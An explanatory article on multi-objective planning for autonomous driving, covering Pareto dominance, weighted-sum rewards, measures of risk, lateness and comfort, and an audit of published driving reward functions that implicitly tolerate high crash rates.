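# Planning with Several Objectives: Pareto Fronts and Single Rewards in Autonomous Driving

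## The planning problem, dominance and the Pareto front

An autonomous car has stopped behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane on a two-way street. The car can wait for the van to leave or go round it in the oncoming lane. Waiting carries little risk of a crash but may make the passenger late. Going round saves time but adds risk, and doing it abruptly also makes the ride unpleasant. No option is best on every objective, so the car's designer has to decide how much of one objective the software should give up for another.

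Multi-objective planning is the study of planning problems with several objectives. An *objective* is a criterion by which a designer judges the car's behavior. The three objectives here are risk, lateness and discomfort, and lower is better for each.

*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) considers a car in a narrow or partly blocked lane that must yield to an approaching ambulance, never cross the double yellow centre line and keep a minimum clearance from everything around it. There may be no manoeuvre that does all three. In that case, a controller that treats every rule as absolute finds no solution and stops, which turns the car into an obstruction. The paper cites reports of robotaxis blocking an ambulance in San Francisco and of a similar event in Austin.

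### Plans, policies and rewards

A *plan* is a fixed route or trajectory that the car can follow. Plans work when the car can predict fairly well what will happen. When other road users might act in several ways, the car needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the next action in every situation. For example, "pass the van now" is a plan, while "pass if the oncoming lane is clear for a hundred metres, otherwise wait and look again" is a policy.

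The usual mathematical model for finding policies is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states (say, the positions and speeds of the car, the van and the oncoming traffic), actions (say, brake, hold speed or steer out) and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The model also assigns a number, the *reward*, to each step. An algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually weighting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

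In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020), a simulated car has to get from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 metres. It earns one point for reaching the target lane in time. It loses λ points at every step in which any vehicle brakes hard, and another λ points at every step in which any vehicle travels dangerously slowly. λ alone sets the trade-off between reaching the lane and driving safely.

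The alternative is to keep the objectives separate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, which differs from an ordinary one only in that the reward is a list with one entry for each objective. The value of a policy is then also a list. When values are single numbers, all policies can be ranked from best to worst. With lists, there may be no way to rank two policies, because one can be better on the first entry and worse on the second.

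For a plan, the corresponding list is its *cost vector*. With three objectives, a plan p has the cost vector

c(p) = (risk of p, lateness of p, discomfort of p).

### Five plans for the blocked lane

Suppose the car behind the van has five plans to choose from. The numbers below are invented. Risk is the number of crashes per 10 million such manoeuvres, lateness is the percent chance of missing the arrival time, and discomfort is a score from 0 to 10.

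| Plan | Risk | Lateness | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for the van | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| B: edge out and pass slowly | 6 | 25 | 3.5 |
| C: pass promptly | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| D: swerve past | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| E: wait longer and pull away very gently | 3 | 45 | 1 |

(E is riskier than A because, on this imaginary street, a car that stands longer gives more drivers the chance to run into it from behind.)

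One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, p dominates q when cᵢ(p) ≤ cᵢ(q) for every objective i, and cᵢ(p) < cᵢ(q) for at least one. Plan C scores 9 on risk, 4 on lateness and 4 on discomfort, while plan D scores 12, 5 and 8. C is lower on all three, so it dominates D. Someone who cares only about these three objectives has no reason to choose D, the swerve.

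Checking that the other four plans are non-dominated could take a comparison of every pair, but there is a shortcut. A plan that alone has the lowest cost on some objective cannot be dominated, since any rival is worse on that objective. A alone has the lowest risk, C the lowest lateness and E the lowest discomfort. That leaves B, which is best at nothing:

- A does not dominate B, because A's lateness is 40 and B's is 25.
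- C does not dominate B, because C's risk is 9 and B's is 6.
- D does not dominate B, because D's risk is 12.
- E does not dominate B, because E's lateness is 45.

So A, B, C and E are non-dominated. The *Pareto front* is the set of their cost vectors: (1, 40, 2), (6, 25, 3.5), (9, 4, 4) and (3, 45, 1). Moving from any of these to any other lowers at least one cost and raises at least one other.

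Definitions of dominance vary slightly between papers. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) requires the dominating trajectory to be strictly better on every cost. C also dominates D under this rule. If D had matched C on risk and lateness and been worse only on discomfort, C would have dominated D under the more common rule above but not under this one.

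Dominance also depends on which plans are compared. Only C dominates D, because the other three plans have a much higher chance of arriving late. A planner that failed to find C would therefore report D as non-dominated, which would be correct among the four plans it had. Wu and Lyu caution that their own algorithm's output is likewise non-dominated only among the candidates it has explored.

The same dependence makes it hard to conclude much from the number of options that survive. In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) ran a dominance check on recordings of automated vehicles at four intersections and on a stretch of freeway in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment of driving on safety, efficiency and interaction (how smoothly the vehicle moved and braked). Only 43 moments, or 0.23% of the total, were non-dominated, and Elayan and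 Kontar conclude that doing well on all three at once is rare. That may be true, but the count is weak evidence for it. The percentage implies roughly 18,700 moments. If their three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 of them would be non-dominated on average. The check also compares moments from different streets, which were not options open to the same car. A planner needs to compare alternatives for the same car at the same time, such as A, B, C, D and E.

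### Where the ideas come from

The idea of Pareto optimality comes from economics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined two parties to a contract, Robinson Crusoe paying wages and Friday supplying labour, and looked for the terms from which no small change would benefit both. He named the set of such terms the contract curve. In 1906, Vilfredo Pareto gave a similar definition for all the members of a society. Both men compared the welfare of different people, whereas planning compares the different objectives of one decision. According to Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, the phrase Pareto "optimum" dates from a 1950 discussion of income distribution by the economist I. M. D. Little, and it seems to have reached the journals of mathematical optimization only around 1970. By then, mathematicians had been using the idea for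 two decades under other names, such as "efficient" and "admissible".

Decision analysts were working on the same problem in the 1960s. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described each alternative by a sequence of scores, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. Robot planning followed later. Fujimura (1996), in *Path Planning with Multiple Objectives*, observed that most path planners produced a single path, optimal by one criterion, and sought a set of paths that would allow a choice among safety, time and energy use.

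### Choosing among the plans that remain

Dominance removes one of the five plans but cannot rank the other four. Moving from A to C adds 8 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres and 2 points of discomfort, but cuts the chance of arriving late from 40% to 4%. A passenger on the way to an operation might want that trade, while one on the way to the shops might not. The table can't settle which plan is better, so the choice has to depend on somebody's preferences. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of their textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, frame the remaining question as how much achievement on one objective the decision maker will give up to improve another by a fixed amount.

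A *scalarization* is any rule that turns a cost vector into one number, and so into a ranking. The most common is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each cost by a *weight* and adds the results:

score of p = w₁ × risk + w₂ × lateness + w₃ × discomfort.

The plan with the lowest score wins. With all three weights set to 1, the scores are 43 for A, 34.5 for B, 17 for C, 25 for D and 49 for E, so the car passes promptly. If the weight on risk goes up to 10, A wins with 52 and the car waits. If the weight on discomfort is 20 and the others are 1, E wins with 68. The weights act as exchange rates between the objectives, and the plan depends on them heavily. D can never win while the weights are positive, because C always scores lower. (Nor can B, as it happens, although no plan dominates it.)

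Designers use scalarizations at two points. In the first approach, the designer fixes the trade-off before planning by choosing weights or some other scalarization, and the planner searches for the one plan or policy that scores best. Standard single-objective algorithms apply directly, and the car computes only what it will use. Hayes and colleagues consider it appropriate to use a method that returns a single policy if the preferences are fully known and unlikely to change.

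Choosing weights is difficult because the designer has to state the trade-off before seeing which outcomes are possible. Keeney, surveying the practice of decision analysis in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), called putting numbers on preferences the weakest link in the procedure. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also note that appropriate weights are often hard to choose before solving the problem, and their results show why. They ran their freeway planners with the penalty weight λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, using 5,000 simulations for each setting. A larger penalty should increase safety and reduce the number of successful lane changes, but for two of the planners with cruder models of other drivers, safety fell as λ increased around 2. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the heavier penalty made these planners more cautious, which kept the car on the road longer and exposed it to more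 unsafe events, even though hard braking per kilometre went down.

Hayes and colleagues describe how designers often set a reward, watch what the resulting policy does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. That behaviour may still be far from the best available. Their example is a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. One team trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several scalarizations on the same task and found some policies that were better than the original ones.

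The second approach computes the alternatives first and chooses afterwards. The planner returns A, B, C and E with their cost vectors, and a person or a stored preference picks one. Wu and Lyu's method first finds the smallest relaxation of the negotiable traffic rules that makes some manoeuvre possible, then returns a set of non-dominated alternatives with their costs, without committing to any one set of weights. Whoever chooses can compare the options' costs, and when preferences change, the car can switch to another plan on the list without planning again. In principle, explanations improve too, because a passenger learns more from "C had a 4% chance of being late and A had 40%" than from a difference of 26 points in a weighted sum.

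A Pareto front can be very large and take a lot of computation, and Hayes and colleagues warn that much of this effort may go into options that the user would never want. Once the front is computed, one option still has to be chosen. A passenger cannot study a table of options in the few seconds a car has behind a van, so the preference will usually have to be built into the car beforehand, as a rule for choosing from the front.

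The two approaches can be combined. Hayes and colleagues recommend collecting whatever is known about the user's preferences beforehand and computing only the plans that those preferences could favour. If a designer knows that the passenger's preferences amount to a weighted sum but does not know the weights, A, C and E are enough. If a weighted sum might be the wrong form, B has to stay on the list. In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, MacCrimmon (1968) compared dominance, weighting, priority orders and several other techniques on a simplified choice of weapon system, and concluded that a combination is often more feasible than any one of them alone. All of these methods take the cost vectors as given, so if the true risk of passing promptly were 90 crashes per 10 million instead of 9, they would all be applied to the wrong numbers.

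## Measuring risk, task success and comfort

The figures for the five plans depend on how the designer measures each objective. Risk in that table is a count of crashes, so a crash that scrapes a mirror adds as much as one that kills a cyclist. Lateness is the chance of missing the arrival time, whether by one minute or by thirty. Other reasonable measures would sometimes change the order of the plans.

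### Risk

The simplest measure of risk is the probability of a collision, but it is hard to estimate because crashes are rare. In ten million trials of plan C, a tester would expect nine crashes, give or take about three by chance. Plan B would be expected to have six, so the tester could not reliably tell the two plans apart.

Collision probability also leaves out severity. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the most basic safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which makes a low-speed bump as costly as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The usual remedy is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each kind of crash by its severity and adds the results:

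expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + ...

The severities then need a scale. Some reward functions in the review assign a different penalty to each type of road user. Others base the penalty on the damage done, which a simulator can compute but a real car can hardly estimate. Another makes the penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed at impact, so at higher speeds doubling the speed roughly quadruples the penalty.

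Expected harm does not distinguish many small crashes from one large one. Suppose that the car can pass the van slowly or fast, with these invented figures:

| | Crashes per 10 million | Harm per crash | Expected harm per 10 million | Average harm in the worst 1 per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pass | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Fast pass | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The fast pass has a lower collision probability, but the two passes have the same expected harm. The last column gives an example of *conditional value at risk*, the average harm over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, which is lower for the slow pass.

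In finance, analysts often average the worst 5% of outcomes. For the van, that would mean the worst 500,000 of 10 million manoeuvres, which include every crash of either kind, so the average would be 9/500,000 for both plans. To separate the plans, the designer has to average over a fraction smaller than 9 in 10 million, where there is very little data.

Because crashes are rare, engineers often measure near misses instead. The most common measure is *time to collision*, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A typical penalty is the inverse of this number, applied only when the number falls below a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues report that time to collision works better than distance alone, because small values are typical of situations that need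 an immediate response.

Time to collision also leaves out severity, and it is infinite for two cars travelling two metres apart at the same speed. It can also mislead when cars move sideways, because the formula leaves out the sideways gap between them. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car whose neighbour cuts in. The shortest time to collision was 3.9 seconds when the car predicted the cut-in and braked early, and 1.3 seconds when it changed lanes instead. The car didn't crash in either case, and the shorter time is only weak evidence that changing lanes was more dangerous.

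Elayan and Kontar add that such measures assume human reaction times, which automated vehicles don't share. Their safety score uses a neural network to estimate the normal spacing between road users in a given situation, and treats unusually close spacing as risk. The score accounts for more directions and more context, but the network's average error was 6.4 metres, which is longer than most cars.

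Companies and regulators also judge whole fleets by miles per collision or miles per *disengagement*, which is when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cautious safety driver who often takes over can lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision. Neither figure reflects how bad the collisions were or would have been.

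### Task success

A planner can record simply whether the car arrived. That puts a trip abandoned at the first junction on a level with one that ended a street short of the destination. To give partial credit, many designers reward progress, for example at each step:

progress = (route left before the step − route left after it) / length of the whole route.

Over a completed trip, these fractions add up to 1. Knox and colleagues found a flaw in this formula. One car might always stop halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, but most people would much prefer the second as a taxi because it never strands them halfway.

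Cruder measures of progress reward speed or distance travelled, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car can then earn reward while driving away from its goal. Rewarding the car for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal avoids this problem but doesn't reflect the route it must take by road. Rewarding it for keeping to a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, doesn't account for traffic or weather.

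Delay is closer to what passengers care about, but designers can measure it in more than one way. They might use the probability of arriving after the deadline, or the expected number of minutes late. Suppose one plan has a 40% chance of being a minute late and another has a 4% chance of being 20 minutes late. The first is more likely to be late, but the second has a longer expected delay, at 0.8 minutes against 0.4. A passenger catching a train should probably care about the chance of being late, because missing the train by one minute is as bad as missing it by twenty.

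### Comfort

Most comfort measures start from acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how much people tolerate. In a moving simulator, 23 people with their eyes closed each felt 136 short movements forwards, backwards or sideways and rated the discomfort. The researchers converted the ratings to seven labels. A typical participant found forward acceleration "Excellent" up to 0.28 m/s², at best "So-so" from 0.89 to 1.23 m/s², and "Terrible" above 2.12 m/s². The limits for sideways movement were 0.25 m/s² lower. The strongest movement tested peaked at 2 m/s², so the limit for "Terrible" is an extrapolation.

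Those limits look strict compared with the results of a more recent study in a real car. Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, drove 41 passengers round a test track in an automated vehicle that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates but accepted the hardest when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. Being able to see may explain part of the difference, since the simulator's participants said that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable. A planner with one fixed braking limit would penalize an emergency stop that its passengers thought reasonable.

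Published limits for jerk differ. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the limit at 0.9 m/s³, and *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* sets it at 1 m/s³, with an acceleration limit of 2 m/s². Elayan and Kontar use 2.5 m/s³, which about three quarters of the automated vehicles in their recordings exceeded at some point. De Winkel and colleagues tested jerk up to 15 m/s³ and found that discomfort fell slightly as jerk rose, perhaps because the highest-jerk movements were also the shortest. They do not rule out that greater jerk makes a ride worse.

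Some of the disagreement may come from how the data are processed. Engineers usually smooth acceleration data before calculating jerk, and heavier smoothing lowers the peaks. De Winkel and colleagues suspect that earlier studies smoothed away jerks that people would have found uncomfortable. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard test plan for braking comfort, which would at least make results easier to compare.

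The international standard ISO 2631-1 treats discomfort as a matter of vibration. For horizontal motion, its measure is

a_w = √[(1/T) ∫ (a_x² + a_y²) dt],

where T is the duration and a_x and a_y are the forward and sideways accelerations, after a filter that gives more weight to the frequencies people feel most. This is a *root mean square* (RMS), a kind of average in which large values count for more. Below 0.315 m/s² a ride counts as not uncomfortable, and above 2 m/s² as extremely uncomfortable, with several overlapping bands between.

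Manzour and colleagues applied this measure to a simulated car that crashed when it failed to predict a cut-in. They compared the three seconds before the crash with the same three seconds when the car predicted the cut-in and braked early. Early braking reduced peak deceleration by 31.5% and RMS jerk by 58.7%, but the ISO measure by only about 7%, from 1.52 to 1.42 m/s². These figures come from a single run of each version. In the simulator study by de Winkel and colleagues, the ISO vibration measure alone explained about 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while a different ISO measure, designed for shocks, explained 61%. The vibration standard therefore seems to be a poor measure of comfort during single manoeuvres such as passing a van.

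Motion sickness builds up with exposure, so its usual measure is a total:

motion sickness dose = √[∫ a² dt],

where a is again a filtered acceleration. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this formula to simulated trips through a roundabout. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception* leaves sickness out for the same kind of manoeuvre, on the ground that it takes minutes to assess, which seems the better choice. Diels, Ye and colleagues, in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles*, object that the standard way of predicting sickness gives the percentage of passengers who vomit, when milder sickness is of more interest. It also leaves out whether passengers can see the road and which way they face.

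Comfort is also partly psychological. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft with the human driver hidden behind a screen. They found that a passenger could be at ease with the driving while physically uncomfortable, so no formula based on acceleration alone can represent both.

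### Peaks, totals and averages

A peak and a total can rank the same two rides differently. Suppose that two ten-minute rides are perfectly smooth except for some braking, and leave out the filters for simplicity:

| Braking | Peak (m/s²) | Dose | RMS (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second at 3 m/s² | 3 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| 20 seconds in all at 1 m/s² | 1 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

The first ride has the higher peak, but the second has the higher dose and average. If the second ride continued smoothly for another 20 minutes, its dose would stay at 4.5 but its average would fall to 0.11, below that of the first ride. A planner that minimized the average could therefore improve its score by taking a long, smooth detour.

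De Winkel and colleagues found that peak acceleration predicted discomfort better than RMS acceleration did. Their statistical models explained 75% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings when they used peak acceleration, and 57% when they used RMS acceleration. But participants rated one short movement at a time, so the result does not show how passengers judge a ride with twenty mild stops.

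The choice of measure also affects how easy planning is. A Markov decision process adds up a reward at each step. Squared acceleration fits this well, because the total for a ride is the sum of the totals for its parts. Peak acceleration can't be summed this way, since two stops at 3 m/s² have a peak of 3, not 6. The designer can solve this by storing the highest value so far in the state and penalizing only increases, so that the first stop adds a penalty of 3 and the second adds none, but this makes the state larger and the search slower.

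The ISO measure for shocks raises each peak to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root, so two shocks of size 1 score 1.12. A planner can add up the sixth powers step by step and take the root at the end. The root doesn't affect how plans rank on comfort alone, but it changes how much comfort counts in a weighted sum with risk.

The conditional value at risk of a trip is not generally the sum of the values for each minute, because the worst 1% of trips need not contain the worst 1% of each minute. The probability of arriving late depends on the total travel time, so the planner has to keep the elapsed time in the state.

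### Units and composite scores

Dominance needs only an order within each objective. If the designer squared every discomfort score in the table of five plans, A, B, C and E would still be non-dominated, since squaring positive numbers leaves their order unchanged. (This holds for costs that are known. When a cost is an average over uncertain outcomes, squaring before averaging can change the order.)

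A weighted sum needs much more, because its choice of plan can depend on the units. With a weight of 10 on risk and 1 on each of the other two objectives, plan A wins and the car waits. If the designer then counts crashes per million instead of per 10 million but keeps the weights, A scores 43 and C scores 17, and the car passes. Multiplying the weight on risk by ten restores the original choice.

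Squaring the discomfort scores is harder to undo. With a weight of 10 on discomfort and 1 on the others, C has the lowest total, 53. After squaring, E has the lowest total, 58, and C's rises to 173. No new weight can restore all the old trade-offs, because going from 3 to 4 on the discomfort scale now adds more to the total than going from 1 to 2.

A designer can make the units comparable by converting them all to money. Knox and colleagues suggest asking what people would pay for each outcome, and note that US agencies already do this for small risks of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Moving from A to C in the table adds 8 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres. If one in a hundred crashes is fatal, the added deaths cost about 9 cents per manoeuvre, before counting injuries and damage. The designer can compare that with what the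 passenger would pay for a better chance of arriving on time, although someone else may bear the risk.

A more common method is to rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The result has no units, but the trade-offs depend on the extreme values among the plans the designer compared. Suppose the designer rescales all five plans and adds the results with a weight of 1.5 on lateness and 1 on the other objectives. C has the lowest total, 1.16 against A's 1.46. If the designer first removes D, a swerve that nobody would choose because C dominates it, the ranges for risk and discomfort shrink and differences on those objectives count for more. A then has the lowest total, 1.65 against C's 2.00, so whether the car passes or waits depends on whether D was included.

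Composite scores raise the same problem within a single objective. Elayan and Kontar rescaled five measures from 0 to 1, reversed them so that higher was better, and grouped them into three scores. The safety score used only the spacing measure. The efficiency score was the average of the distance to the vehicle in front and how strongly the vehicle behind amplified changes in speed. The interaction score was the average of jerk and deceleration.

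An average of two measures is a weighted sum with weights of one half. Suppose one moment of driving has jerk of 0.2 and deceleration of 0.6, both rescaled, and another has 0.5 and 0.2. Equal weights give scores of 0.40 and 0.35, so the second looks smoother. If jerk counted three times as much as deceleration, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.43, and the first would look smoother. Any "safety score" that combines near misses, speeding and hard braking also has weights, even if its designer never wrote them down.

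This affects how to read Elayan and Kontar's finding that 0.23% of moments were non-dominated. If one moment is at least as good as another on all five measures and better on at least one, it also dominates on the three averaged scores. But a moment can dominate on the three scores without dominating on the five measures. With complete data, keeping the five measures separate would therefore leave at least as many non-dominated moments as averaging them, and probably more. Elayan and Kontar also filled in missing values from similar moments, for example when there was no vehicle in front, so some moments may be non-dominated only because of an estimated value.

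The non-dominated moments had higher average scores than the rest, at 0.92 against 0.76 for safety and 0.76 against 0.50 for interaction. This is expected, since they were selected for scoring well. The typical gap between a moment and the best observed trade-offs was largest for interaction, at 0.45, compared with 0.19 for safety and 0.15 for efficiency. That gives some reason to look at jerk and braking first, though the gaps depend on the rescaling.

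The figure also cannot show that the other 99.77% of the driving was poor. A moment can score well for smoothness because the car has failed to brake for something ahead, and the score does not include what happened next. The recordings cover a narrow range of driving, with only left turns at the intersections and mostly a single lane on the freeway.

### Missing objectives and double counting

Knox and colleagues devised checks for auditing reward functions, and two of them apply to any list of objectives. One is to ask whether anything important is missing. A planner has no basis for avoiding a harm that none of its objectives measures. Without lateness, A would dominate B, C and D, leaving only A and E, so the car would never pass the van. Without discomfort, a violent manoeuvre with the same risk and lateness as C would be as good as C.

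Reward functions often leave out comfort, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications where this is the case. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen as a result in a widely used type of driving simulator, where a car can go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. Policies trained there learned to avoid collisions by braking and swerving at the last moment, with jerks far beyond those of even aggressive human drivers. Their safety results looked good, but nobody inside a real car would accept the manoeuvres. Rothenhäusler and colleagues then restricted the available actions to a comfortable range at every step, which kept violations of their comfort limits below 1%.

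The other check is whether the same harm is counted twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. In a weighted sum, the overlap gives that damage more weight than the designer chose. With a weight of 3 on risk and 1 on the other objectives, plan C has a lower total than A (35 against 45), so the car passes. If a second term repeats the risk figure, also with a weight of 3, A has the lower total (48 against 62), so the car waits. An exact copy doesn't affect dominance, because it puts the plans in the same order as the original. Designers usually fix the overlap by moving the shared part into its own term or removing it from all but one.

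Risk and comfort can also overlap in passengers' ratings. In the experiment reported in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), passengers rated their comfort continuously during a ride. A pedestrian made no difference to the ratings when the car drove calmly, but passengers were least comfortable when it drove dynamically with a pedestrian present. Such ratings evidently include a sense of danger, so a designer who adds them to a separate risk term may be counting some of the danger twice. But fear is unpleasant even when the car was never going to hit anyone, so removing it from the comfort score would leave out a real harm. The designer has to decide whether the rating represents the passenger's experience or the chance of a crash, and only the first belongs under comfort.

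## Reading the trade-offs hidden in a single reward

A designer who adds risk, lateness and discomfort together in a single reward has decided how many late arrivals to accept in order to avoid one crash, even if nobody has calculated the number. Anyone who knows the weights can do so.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the *exchange rate* between two objectives is the ratio of their weights. With a weight of 10 on risk and 1 on lateness, the total stays the same if risk falls by one unit and lateness rises by ten. Doubling every weight doubles every total but doesn't change the ratios, so the choice of plan stays the same. An unweighted sum also has exchange rates, because leaving out the weights is the same as setting them all to 1.

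Take the plans for the blocked lane, keep the weights on lateness and discomfort at 1, and call the weight on risk w. Plan A (waiting) has risk 1, lateness 40 and discomfort 2, so its total is w + 42. Plan C (passing promptly) has 9, 4 and 4, so its total is 9w + 8. The two tie when

w + 42 = 9w + 8,

which gives w = 4.25. Below that weight, C has the lowest total of the five plans and the car passes. Above it, A has the lowest total and the car waits.

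One unit of risk is one crash in 10 million manoeuvres. One unit of lateness is one percentage point, or 100,000 late arrivals in the same number of manoeuvres. At a risk weight of 4.25, one crash therefore counts as much as 425,000 late arrivals. A designer who sets a lower weight values a crash at less than that. With all three weights at 1, for example, a crash counts as much as 100,000 late arrivals.

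Counting the outcomes gives the same answer. Over 10 million manoeuvres, C causes 8 more crashes than A and 3.6 million fewer late arrivals. C also adds 2 points of discomfort per manoeuvre, which at these weights offsets 200,000 of the late arrivals avoided. That leaves 3.4 million avoided late arrivals for 8 extra crashes, or 425,000 per extra crash.

If each late passenger loses ten minutes, 425,000 late arrivals come to about eight years of waiting. If one crash in a hundred kills someone, the rate is about 800 years of waiting for each death. People can discuss whether that is too much or too little, which is hard to do with "4.25".

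The same procedure works for any reward:

1. Pick two plans, or two possible drives, that differ on the objectives in question.
2. Find the weight, or the chance of a crash, at which they score the same.
3. Restate the answer in crashes, minutes or money.
4. Ask whether anyone responsible for the car would sign it.

In a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two objectives is the ratio of their weights, but few real rewards are that simple. Most add up terms at every time step, cap some of them and stop accumulating when the car crashes. Comparing whole drives accounts for all of this.

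### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind in 2021. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. They studied ten of the papers closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details, and could score the rewards in nine. (In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.)

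"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines nine published reward functions. For each one, it compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions give the car that crashes a higher total reward.

One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and gives one point for each metre of progress. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip collects about 501 points, compared with zero for a parked car. On the damage scale that Knox and colleagues describe, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount it gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A penalty a million times larger would cancel only 20 metres of progress.

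Another of the seven, for a system called CIRL, deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. It also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second in which the car overlaps the oncoming lane. One second in the oncoming lane, which a car needs to get round a delivery van, therefore costs as much as the penalties for hitting ten pedestrians. (A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.)

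The count of seven warrants some caution because one of the rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody, and Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several others. But the two totals mostly differed by hundreds or thousands of points, so different assumptions would be unlikely to change which total was higher.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues asked how much crash risk the reward would accept for the sake of arriving. They looked for the chance of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

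G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash at that point:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)].

The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving.

In the worked example, parking scores −5, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −10. Arriving is 15 points better than parking and crashing is 5 points worse, so setting out and parking score equally on average when there are 5 successes for every 15 crashes, or one for every three. Setting out scores better when the probability of success, p, is above 0.25. If a trip is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, then at this break-even rate the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the failed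 one for each crash, or 0.83 km per collision.

The two real rewards came out at 0.11 km per collision, for turning at an intersection, and 1.02 km, for driving through a crowd. (The appendix prints a total of −515.71 for crashing in the crowd, which leaves out the car's speed. With the speed included the total is about −2,342, and this is the value that gives 1.02 km.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels between crashes by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver would be acceptable under the stricter of the two rewards. So none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Police reports miss many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but this is very unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

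Fixing this takes a much larger penalty. In the worked case, the total for crashing would have to fall from −10 to about −30,000 to require 2,000 km between crashes.

The intersection reward deducts 0.05 points for each second and 10 points for a collision, so a collision loses as many points as 200 seconds of waiting. Each simulated drive ended after at most 60 seconds, so waiting never lost more points than a collision. Without such a limit, a car stuck behind an obstacle could score better by crashing than by waiting, a danger that Abouelazm and colleagues also point out.

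Researchers probably missed these rates because of how they chose their rewards. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned a sum of several terms by trial and error. A designer working this way sees how the car drives but may never calculate what the reward implies. The adjustments also suit one algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training, and nobody knows what the same reward will produce under other conditions. Knox and colleagues do accept changing a reward when watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what the reward should achieve.

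In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included terms for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These terms add trade-offs of their own. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car changes lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

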